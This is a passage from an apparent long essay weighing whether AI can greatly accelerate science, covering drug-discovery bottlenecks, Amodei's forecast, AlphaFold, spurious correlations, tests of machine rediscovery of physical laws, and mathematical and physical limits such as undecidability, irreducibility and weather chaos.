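This explanation is still a hypothesis. In the model, a small fall in validity is enough to cancel huge gains in speed, but nobody has measured whether average validity fell over those decades. Scannell's other explanations concern markets and rules more than biology. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of cheap old ones, regulators have become more cautious, and companies spent freely while profits were high. Scannell told Lubroth that the trend has also changed, with the number of new drugs per dollar roughly flat since 2010.

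The model implies that if the biological tests are poor, an AI system that proposes a thousand times as many candidates will mostly produce more failures. It also implies that using AI to make the tests slightly better would have a very large benefit, and Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that use AI to learn from human data. Trials of AI-designed drugs will help to show which effect is stronger. The obstacles to better tests are partly commercial. A company that pays for a better model of a disease may lose the benefit when competitors see its early trial results and copy its target. Academics get little credit for the tedious work of checking whether a mouse model predicts anything.

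### Amodei's limits and his forecast

Some people who expect dramatic progress from AI accept much of this argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay that imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days. He lists five things that limit what it can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
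- Data may be missing. Like Kelly, he gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a superintelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people restrict what anyone can do, for instance in clinical trials.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

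Amodei still expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time, but "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year, according to passages that Glenn Lockwood excerpted on his website.

Amodei's forecast assumes that AI does the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and inventing new methods, with robots or people doing the physical work. In his view, more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR or a new kind of microscope. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He argues that the same few people tend to make them, that many are independent of one another, and that some could have come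 years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see how to edit genes with it.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed the strange repeated DNA in 1987, but experiments didn't show that it belongs to an immune system until 2007, and gene editing followed five years later. So at least part of the delay was spent waiting for experimental results. Some scientists make several discoveries, which suggests skill, as Amodei says, but may also reflect the better funding and equipment that follow a first success.

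Amodei's forecast also depends on what counts as progress. Ten times as many new tools could appear in five years without many new treatments reaching patients, because trials in people often take years. He expects intelligence to get around such limits over time, perhaps by replacing some animal experiments or improving the trial system. He gives reasons for this but doesn't estimate how much time each change would save.

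In a footnote quoted in the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI will probably help build more powerful AI, but that other limits will eventually restrict how much this speeds up the rest of science. A commenter in the thread replied that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be bypassed. That is fair, but it doesn't settle how soon someone will find ways to bypass them, which the speed of science depends on.

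### Faster and fewer experiments

*Think Twice* (2013) gives a more detailed reply to Kelly, arguing that a superintelligence could choose better experiments and run them faster, with less material and many at once. The essay describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and raises the possibility of warehouses full of such machines. A physicist could similarly drop a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber, rather than a weight from a tower, and repeat the experiment thousands of times.

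Running experiments in parallel helps most when they are independent and short. Studying a thousand mice at once doesn't shorten a two-year study of ageing. Warehouses of robots can run many tests, but this helps little if the tests poorly predict what happens in patients.

Choosing better experiments may save much more. In an invented example, exactly one of 1,000 genes causes a fault in a cell. A researcher can switch off any group of genes and see whether the fault disappears, but each experiment takes a week. Testing the genes one at a time takes about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. Switching off half of the remaining candidates each week identifies the gene in ten weeks.

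The ten experiments can run at the same time. The researcher gives each gene a ten-digit binary number. The first experiment switches off every gene whose first digit is 1, the second every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. After a week, the ten results give the number of the faulty gene. No intelligence could guarantee the answer with nine experiments, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Any intelligence would also have to wait a week for the results. Real biology is harder, since a fault often has many causes, results are noisy, and switching off half of a cell's genes would probably kill it.

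Simulation could avoid the waiting altogether. *Think Twice* argues that once researchers have verified part of a model against reality, they can run that part millions of times faster than the real process. Engineers already do this with bridges, because they know the relevant laws and can calculate with them. Kelly had anticipated this argument, and accepted that people would simulate cells one day, but said they would have to check the simulations against real cells, at the speed of real cells. Researchers may have to do this only once for each part of the model, so simulation could still save a great deal of time later.

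The essay also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within six years and, by the essay's guess, innovation ran three to four times as fast as before. Experiments were not inherently faster in 1943 than in 1933, so money, people and urgency must have accounted for much of the increase. The comparison somewhat overstates the wartime speedup, because engineers had built working radar and flown a jet before the war began. It is better evidence that a large effort can speed up development than that it can speed up discovery.

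### AlphaFold and its data

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the strongest example of computation replacing experiments. Finding one shape by experiment could take a doctoral student years, and AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* reports that Demis Hassabis called this "a billion years of PhD time done in one year".

That figure comes from counting each prediction as about five years of a student's work. Nobody would have spent those years on most of the proteins, and many of the shapes may never matter. Still, AlphaFold produced more than a thousand predictions for each known structure it learned from, and a biologist who needs a shape can now often look it up. Kelly's general claim that thinking cannot replace experiments does not hold for this task.

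But AlphaFold depended on the decades of experiments behind those known structures. Experimental methods had improved greatly, and Scannell and Bosley noted in 2016 that databases of protein structures had 300 times as many entries as 25 years earlier. In a regular contest called CASP, teams also predicted structures that experimenters had found but not yet published, which showed which methods worked. Few other problems in biology have such a large and uniform collection of correct answers, or such a clear way to score predictions.

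Knowing a protein's shape is also only one step towards a drug. As Benjamin Jones points out, researchers must still learn how the cell modifies the protein, find a compound that acts on it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. He therefore concludes that AlphaFold, though a huge gain on a narrow set of tasks, does not on its own speed up drug design very much.

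Ryu's *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* similarly argues that the weakest of four stages of research holds back the total. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the paper's model, which multiplies the productivities of the four stages. If productivity at one stage rises tenfold, so does the total, however low the others are. The bottleneck appears only with an average like Jones's, in which strength at one stage cannot fully make up for weakness at another.

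### Papers and progress

Even when research gets faster, scientific institutions affect how much of the extra work becomes useful knowledge. In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that AI could help individual scientists while harming science as a whole. They describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers has grown exponentially without matching growth in progress. Universities and funders reward scientists for publishing. If AI makes papers easier to write but discoveries no easier to make, reviewers and readers will have more to sort through, including more errors by people who use AI tools without understanding them. In their view, AI has so far been, on balance, an unhealthy shock to science.

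The paradox doesn't show that institutions are to blame for slow progress. If discoveries simply get harder to find, scientists would also have to do more and more research, and publish more papers, to keep progress steady. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest where the extra papers are wrong or repetitive, because those papers take up time that people could spend on something better.

In a large study of published papers, Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that AI tools expand the impact of individual scientists but narrow the focus of science as a whole. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites the study to argue against relying on AI to repair science. One plausible reason is that AI tools work best on questions with plenty of data, so the scientists who use them gather around those questions. This would lead to more duplicated work and leave other subjects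 neglected. But a study of published papers cannot easily separate the effect of the tools from differences in the kind of scientist who adopts them. A narrower focus also may not be a loss if the neglected subjects were unpromising.

Institutions may also need time to adapt. Scannell gave Lubroth an analogy that he credits to David Shaywitz. When American factories first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the old system of shafts and belts, and productivity hardly changed. The big gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many new drug companies are now similarly fitting new technology into old ways of working. If he is right, a weak early effect is a poor guide to the eventual one, though it does count against forecasts of a sudden transformation.

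In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) offers a more hopeful view of institutions. He attributes the rapid progress of the previous decade, rather than to an "AI Singularity", to three practices: researchers share their data, share code that others can run at once, and compete on public problems with a common score. He says machine learning has adopted these practices more fully than any other field. Someone who hears of a new result can reproduce it within minutes and start trying to beat it.

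Donoho argues that progress slows if shared data, shared code or a contest is missing. Researchers have no common target without a contest. Competitors can't build on one another's methods if code isn't shared, as in the million-dollar contest that Netflix held to improve its film recommendations. Outsiders can't take part at all if data isn't shared, as in much clinical research. Donoho thinks that, with the same practices and investment, other techniques could have produced similar progress if deep learning had never taken off.

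The evidence for this is mostly Donoho's long experience of the field, and it is hard to separate from the effect of compute. By his rough estimate, the world's computing capacity grew about 10,000-fold after smartphones appeared, and better ways of organising the work added another factor of 1,000. Progress has also continued since 2023 even though leading AI companies keep the code and data behind their best models secret. But researchers inside each company can still share these with one another, so the secrecy does not refute his explanation.

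Donoho believes other sciences can speed up by adopting the same practices, and CASP suggests that some can. The benefit will depend on how quickly a field can score a new attempt. A computer can rank a new image classifier within minutes, but a contest between dementia treatments would last as long as the clinical trials.

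## The case that data and computation cannot supply new theories

A contest with a common score helps only after someone has decided what to measure. Several scientists and philosophers argue that the most important discoveries are new concepts, such as gravity or the gene, and that these can't be found in data, however much is collected. If they are right, more computing power would speed up the search for patterns, but someone would still have to supply the concepts.

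### Patterns that come from size

The mathematical version of this view began as a reply to Chris Anderson's claim that large datasets make theories unnecessary. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, argued that every sufficiently large database contains regular patterns, whatever the data describe. They relied on Ramsey theory, which studies how large a collection must be before some kind of order has to appear in it.

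The standard example is a party of six. In any such party, at least three guests have all met one another, or at least three are all strangers to one another. To see why, call one guest Ann. Among the other five, there are at least three she has met or at least three she hasn't. Suppose she has met Bob, Carl and Dora. If any two of them have met, those two and Ann have all met one another. If no two of them have met, Bob, Carl and Dora are all strangers to one another. If Ann has instead not met three of the guests, the same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped. Every party of six contains such a group, so finding one provides no information about the guests.

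A related theorem shows that any string of nine 0s and 1s has the same digit at three equally spaced positions. The eight-digit string 01100110 has no such pattern, but adding a 0 creates one at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 creates one at 3, 6 and 9. An analyst who saw an event recur at regular intervals might take the pattern for a law, even if the data came from tossing a coin.

Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious. Their reason is that almost all long strings of digits are random, meaning that no program can compress them much. Fewer than one in 10^82 strings of 2,048 binary digits can be compressed by at least 13.6 per cent.

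This conclusion goes further than the proof. The count treats all possible strings as equally likely, but records of planets or patients are not a random sample of them. The patterns that Ramsey theory guarantees are also small. Any million people must include a group of 12 who all know each other or are all strangers to each other, but they need not include such a group of 40. Ramsey theory therefore does not explain a correlation that runs through half a database.

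Pawliuk and Waddell (2019), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, used the theory to test whether a dataset contains more patterns than it must. If each pair of items in a large dataset is either similar or dissimilar, at least about a quarter of all groups of three must consist entirely of similar pairs or entirely of dissimilar ones. Only an excess over this minimum can be meaningful. They compared how 435 members of the US Congress voted on 16 questions in 1984 and found patterns that chance was very unlikely to produce.

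A simpler example from ordinary statistics shows the same danger. Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 unrelated variables and accepts any correlation so strong that chance would produce it only 1 per cent of the time. The variables form 499,500 pairs, so the researcher will accept about 5,000 correlations that arose by chance.

| Unrelated variables | Pairs | False correlations at the 1 per cent level | Those that pass again on new data |
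|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 |

Ten times as many variables produce a hundred times as many false correlations. One remedy, shown in the last column, is to repeat the test on new data. Another is to set a stricter threshold. If the researcher accepts only correlations that chance would produce once in 50 million pairs, about one in a hundred studies of 1,000 variables will yield a false one. But weak, real correlations will then pass only if the researcher has many more observations of each variable.

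Neither remedy identifies causes. Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather, so the correlation will hold in new data, but banning ice cream would not prevent drownings.

Calude and Longo also doubt that analysts can predict complicated systems by finding similar past cases. In one of their examples, one urn contains 100 numbered balls and a second is empty. Every second, a randomly chosen ball moves to the other urn. The balls will all return to the first urn eventually, but the average wait is about 3 trillion times the age of the universe. An analyst will almost never find a close precedent for the state of such a system. A physicist can still predict that the balls will soon divide roughly evenly, because probability theory does not require a precedent.

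### No free lunch

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published a "no-free-lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases outside their training data when their performance is averaged over every rule that could have produced the data.

Imagine a box with ten numbered buttons, each of which lights either a red or a blue lamp. Someone has pressed the first eight, and the odd buttons gave red and the even ones blue. Four of the 1,024 possible boxes fit these results, one for each combination of colours on the last two buttons. Most people would guess red for button 9 and blue for button 10. Across the four boxes, that guess gets one button right on average, and so does the opposite guess.

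Data alone therefore cannot determine a prediction. A learner also needs a preference for some rules over others, which researchers call its inductive bias. In the example, people prefer the rule that the boxes keep alternating.

The theorem means that more data cannot make up for an unsuitable bias while several rules still fit everything observed. It applies to every learner, so it gives people no advantage over machines, and Newton needed suitable biases too. It does not show that learning from data fails in practice, because most of the rules in its average have no pattern and nobody expects nature to follow them. Hassabis's conjecture that natural patterns share a learnable structure would, if true, explain why some algorithms do well on so many real problems.

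### The cost of reliability

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argued that scaling will not make these models reliable enough for science. Their main evidence is the small exponents in scaling laws. When researchers estimate a quantity by averaging random samples, the error falls with an exponent of 0.5, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many samples. With an exponent of 0.1, the same improvement takes 10 billion times the resources. With an exponent of 0.05, the value for compute in the 2020 scaling law, it takes 10^20 times.

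They also suggested a cause. Neural networks can turn inputs with a bell-shaped distribution into outputs with a quite different one, in which extreme values may be much more common. Coveney and Succi think this ability gives language models much of their power to learn, but may also let errors accumulate. They expect spurious correlations of the kind that Calude and Longo described to make the problem worse.

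The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on which error a scientist cares about. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, cutting the avoidable part of a model's test loss to a tenth takes about 400,000 times the compute, which is still enormous but far below 10^20. A scientist can also use an unreliable model if a proof checker or an experiment catches its mistakes. Coveney and Succi themselves do not consider the wall inevitable for all AI, and recommend paying more attention to the structure of each problem. Reliability also does not guarantee originality, since an encyclopaedia with no errors would still contain no new theory.

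### Powered flight

Felin and Holweg (2024) argued in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from past data, whereas people form causal theories about what might be possible and then produce the data to test them. In one thought experiment, a language model has learned from everything written up to 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would probably do the same.

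Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In the late nineteenth century, much of the evidence seemed to be against it. The geologist Joseph LeConte pointed out in 1888 that no flying animal weighed much more than 50 pounds, and expensive attempts to build flying machines kept failing. The Wright brothers believed in flight anyway and divided the task into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. When their gliders produced less lift than they expected from published figures, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and tested about 200 wing shapes. These measurements existed only because the brothers were pursuing their theory, so nobody could have learned from them beforehand. Felin and Holweg call it "data–belief asymmetry" when a person's belief goes beyond the evidence.

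The evidence was less one-sided than this account suggests. Birds are heavier than air, and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides before he died in 1896. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines have also believed in their ideas against the evidence, and were wrong. The Wrights differed from them partly because they had a good way to find their mistakes. Felin and Holweg's argument is therefore convincing for a model that only imitates existing texts, but less convincing for an AI system that can propose a wing and test it.

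### Orbits without gravity

A machine might also come to a theory by first learning to predict, as astronomy went from Kepler's orbits to Newton's gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with simulated planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They used Newton's laws to generate 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

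Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, to test whether it had also learned about gravity. For our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. A model that already represented gravity should need little more, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, but this model's predictions were poor.

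Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to identify the rule behind the predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. Three left out distance, and none included both masses. As a control, the researchers trained a model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time.

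Models trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict extremely well without the underlying theory. It is less clear what the experiment implies about what machines could discover. The orbit of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the positions gave the model little information about one of the quantities in Newton's law. This may explain part of the failure, but not the formulas that omit distance, which the model could have calculated from the positions. Training also rewarded only correct positions, which the model could predict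 from a good description of orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, examines why gravity failed to emerge and suggests that the inductive biases of transformers influence what they learn.

### Testing for rediscovery

Demis Hassabis has proposed a more ambitious test of whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The test would not work on ordinary models because their training data include the theory. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably remove it.

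Some researchers therefore train models only on old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They suggest testing such models on later inventions and ideas, including Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They report much more modest abilities. After seeing example programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991, their models wrote a few correct one-line programs. In one case, the model received a program that encodes a message and produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

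A collection of old texts can still contain information from after its cutoff date. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from modern introductions to old books and from misdated documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures the problem with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak.

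Old text is also scarce and hard to use. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If that model failed to discover relativity, the cause might be its general weakness rather than the method of learning from text.

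Another approach is to remove a discovery from a modern model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes deleting a result together with the knowledge that leads to it, then giving the model permitted axioms and tools to derive it again. A proof checker or a hidden set of tests would verify the answer. It is difficult to make sure that the model retains nothing useful for the derivation.

A simpler method is to disguise the question. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to decide which of two explanations was a reinterpretation of the facts. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium he thought carried light. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

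| Episode | Correct with the real names | Correct with the names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

Relativity was the exception because its algebra is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The model was small by the standards of 2026, and the test covered only five episodes. But when the model could not recognise an episode, it did no better than chance at choosing between two finished explanations, which is easier than inventing one.

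Memory does not explain every success, however. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) first tested whether models could write down a published formula from a description of the variables alone. All the models succeeded on 9.3 per cent of the tasks, while 39 per cent formed a "discovery moat" where recall failed. Given data, the models beat the published formula more often on the moat tasks. This is evidence of useful work on unfamiliar problems, but a formula can fit the data better without describing the mechanism.

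A model that goes beyond its training data also risks inventing falsehoods. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses a statistical method that estimates how much a collection is missing by counting the facts that appear in it only once. Discoveries must come from the missing part, but so do false statements, which vastly outnumber them. The paper places discoveries on a narrow frontier of plausible guesses but finds that even this frontier does not fully separate them from hallucinations, so something else has to reject the bad guesses.

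### Conjecture and criticism

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch followed the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that people invent theories rather than derive them from data. In his view, all knowledge grows by guessing explanations, criticising them and rejecting the bad ones, and experiments are one kind of criticism.

Deutsch gave an example from calendars in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*. He had seen thousands of dates, all in years that began with 19, before the first year that began with 20. The change did not surprise him, and he expected to wait 17,000 years for the next year that began with 19. He expected this because he knew how calendars work, not because of the dates he had seen.

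David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. A Greek myth explains winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld, but another god with another motive would explain it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be swapped for something else in this way. It also implies that Australia has summer during the European winter, which anyone can check.

Deutsch still holds that discovery has no bound. He thinks that with the right knowledge, people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, and that every solution leads to new problems. He also expects that computers could create explanations, because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. But someone must first work out how to program this ability, and he does not believe faster hardware will supply it. Such a program might think much faster than people,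 but people could in principle understand any explanation.

He therefore accepts that discovery is unlimited but denies that resources alone produce it. His claim about programming looks weaker than it did in 2012, because developers have since built language models with many abilities that nobody programmed or fully understands. Researchers still dispute whether any of these abilities amounts to creating explanations in his sense.

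### Search, self-play and recombination

Machines already carry out a narrow form of conjecture and criticism. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, trying moves and keeping what helped it win. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Computation produced both the data and the knowledge, so a learning machine is not confined to what people have written. But AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules and a definition of winning, which a physicist looking for a new theory does not have.

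Search can also produce explicit laws. In the late 1970s, BACON, a program by the computer scientist Pat Langley, rediscovered Kepler's third law from the distances and periods of planets. Such a search can be very short. Suppose a program divides a power of the period by a power of the distance, trying whole-number powers from 1 to 5. Of the 25 combinations, only the square of the period divided by the cube of the distance is the same for every planet.

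Programs need more help to find Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Pablo Lemos and others, who used a neural network and symbolic regression to recover the law from real orbital data and infer the masses of the planets. But the researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so it began with the idea that bodies have masses and exert forces on one another. Newton had to develop that framework before anyone could fit a formula within it.

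A machine might find new concepts if it had a better goal than prediction. Porcu, El Moukari and colleagues (2025), in *Data Science*, accept Donoho's view that the time between discoveries in computational data science is shrinking towards zero, but argue that only useful discoveries should count. They adapt a standard that Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin proposed for mathematics, under which a useful set of theorems lets people state and prove many other things more briefly. By this standard, a new concept can be preferable even if it predicts nothing new. Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's theory had the same central equations and made the same predictions for the experiments of the time, but Einstein's did not need the aether. A program that searched for brevity could therefore select Einstein's theory, if its search included theories of that kind. Porcu and colleagues leave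 measuring usefulness in data science to others.

People also build new ideas from what they have learned. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) traces the automated version of this to the information scientist Don Swanson, who in 1986 combined two sets of medical papers that hardly referred to each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other reported that blood flows less easily in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Swanson used these published findings to form a new hypothesis, that fish oil might treat the syndrome, and a small clinical trial later supported it.

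Newton likewise drew on Galileo's work on falling bodies and Kepler's on orbits. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, and its acceleration towards the Earth is about 3,600 times smaller, as expected if the Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance. Both figures were available when Newton published his theory in 1687, but people had little reason to compare them unless they already suspected that the same force acts on the apple and the moon.

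## Limits set by mathematics and physics

A machine that could invent theories as well as Newton did would still face limits that don't depend on its ability. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer certain kinds of question, and physicists have calculated how much computing a given amount of energy and matter allows. Some of these limits hold whatever resources anyone adds, while today's computers are still very far from reaching others.

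### Questions no program can always answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Some cases are easy, such as a program that only counts to ten. But suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that no such number exists, is false.

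A modern version of the proof supposes that a program, H, can always determine whether a given program will stop on a given input. A programmer can then use H inside another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it runs H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D receives its own text, it therefore runs forever if H indicates that D will stop, and stops if H indicates that D will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist, however fast the computer is.

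Kurt Gödel had published a related result in 1931. In any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic and that a program can list, there are statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. Turing's result helps explain why. Suppose the axioms prove only true statements and, for every program that runs forever, there is a proof from them that it does. A computer could then run any program while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually the program would stop or the search would find a proof that it never does, and the computer would have solved the problem that Turing showed to be unsolvable.

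These theorems rule out a machine that answers every mathematical question, but they don't limit the number of discoveries. Mathematicians can add axioms that settle some open questions but not others, so mathematics will never run out of things to discover. This supports the claim that discovery is unlimited more than it refutes it.

### Searches that outgrow any computer

For other problems, a method exists but takes too long. Suppose an engineer has to choose between two versions of every part in a machine, and can find a good design only by testing combinations. Ten parts give 1,024 combinations, and each additional part doubles that number. A thousandfold increase in computing power therefore lets the engineer handle only about ten more parts.

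The table starts with a computer that tests a billion combinations a second for a day. The last column shows an easier kind of problem, in which the work grows as the cube of the problem's size.

| Compute | Two-way choices it can search | Size of the easier problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 46 | 44,000 |
| 1,000× | 56 | 440,000 |
| 1,000,000× | 66 | 4.4 million |
| 1,000,000,000× | 76 | 44 million |

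In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd treated the whole universe as the largest possible computer and estimated that it could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since it began. That is too few to test every combination of 400 two-way choices. A quantum computer could search the combinations of about twice as many choices in the same number of steps, so it would raise the limit but not remove it.

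Takahashi (2023) applied the same arithmetic to competition between AI systems in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*. Predicting what rivals will do often takes exponentially more computing as the situation gets more complicated. A system with ten times the compute may therefore predict only slightly further ahead, and it would need an overwhelming advantage to be sure of winning.

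The limit on brute force is certain, but researchers rarely have to test every combination. They can often exploit a problem's structure instead. A computer checking a billion routes a second would take almost two years to find the shortest round trip through 20 cities by trying them all. Yet in 2006, mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points by proving that they could ignore nearly all the others. For this and many similar problems, nobody has proved that the hardest cases need exponential time, though most computer scientists expect that they do. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects in the real world, so an AI system doesn't need perfect solutions to outdo people.

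### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram thinks that much of nature lacks such a structure. Wolfram (2024) answered the title question of *Can AI Solve Science?* with a firm no. He argued that even when scientists know the exact rules of a system, they often can't find out what it will do except by following it step by step, a limit he calls computational irreducibility.

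His best-known example, rule 30, uses rows of black and white cells. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell in the same position in the next row takes the colour of the left neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite colour to the left neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern. The simple way to find its millionth colour is to calculate a million rows.

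Under a different rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. After 1,048,576 steps from a single black cell, the row contains exactly two black cells. Because 1,048,576 is a power of two, a mathematician can work this out without calculating the rows in between. Wolfram calls such shortcuts pockets of reducibility. He believes that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them, and that science consists largely of finding them.

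Wolfram tested whether machine learning could find shortcuts in a system of this kind. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples, then gave it patterns 64 cells wide and 64 steps long to continue. The network usually succeeded where the behaviour was simple, but produced only a rough likeness where the behaviour was complicated. It was very small by the standards of 2024, and Wolfram acknowledged that better engineering might change his conclusions. The test also excluded the obvious solution of running the rule, which current AI systems can do by writing and running a program.

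Wolfram's general argument depends on a principle he proposed but has not proved, that nearly all complicated processes perform equally sophisticated computations. If the principle is true, no scientist or AI system can systematically predict the outcomes of these processes faster than the processes produce them. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether rule 30 has a shortcut, a question his principle alone could not settle.

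Irreducibility is also a milder limit than exponential search. Even if scientists have to simulate every step, doubling the compute lets them simulate twice as many steps. Often they don't need every step, just as an engineer can predict the pressure in a gas cylinder without tracking individual molecules. In a talk reported by Northeastern University, Wolfram called irreducibility "a monster at the gate" but expected language models to notice many patterns that people have missed. He concluded that science will always have more to discover. Like Gödel's argument, his is a reason to doubt that science can be finished, but not that it can be sped up.

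### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Weather forecasters know the main physical laws but can't measure the atmosphere exactly. In a chaotic system, a small error keeps doubling. If it starts at size e, doubles every d days and ruins the forecast when it reaches size E, the forecast lasts for T days:

T = d × log₂(E/e)

Halving the initial error extends a forecast by only the time the error takes to double. If errors double every 1.5 days, instruments ten times as precise extend the forecast by five days, and another five days require instruments ten times as precise again.

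The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is harder to predict than an ordinary chaotic system. Errors in small features, such as the edge of a storm cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales. Better measurements leave errors only in smaller features, where they grow faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last. The table compares ordinary chaos with a hypothetical example of the kind Lorenz described, in which the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds 2.5 days to the forecast and each later one adds half as much as the one before.

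| Initial error | Forecast in days, ordinary chaos | Forecast in days, Lorenz's case |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 | 10 |
| A tenth | 15 | 12.5 |
| A hundredth | 20 | 13.8 |
| A thousandth | 25 | 14.4 |
| Approaching zero | no limit | 15 |

*What are the Ultimate Limits for Multi-scale Weather Predictability?* puts the practical limit of weather prediction in the middle latitudes at about ten days and the ultimate limit at about two weeks. Penn State quoted the atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel as saying that Lorenz had proved that a limit exists "even in principle", but Lorenz's model did not prove this for the real atmosphere because it left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. Simulations that include those processes have given limits of 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

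AI has made weather forecasting much faster and somewhat more accurate. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a model that learned from past weather and produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. The model beat the most accurate conventional system of its type on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Its ten-day forecasts are within the accepted limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted, but a later experiment with GraphCast challenged that limit.

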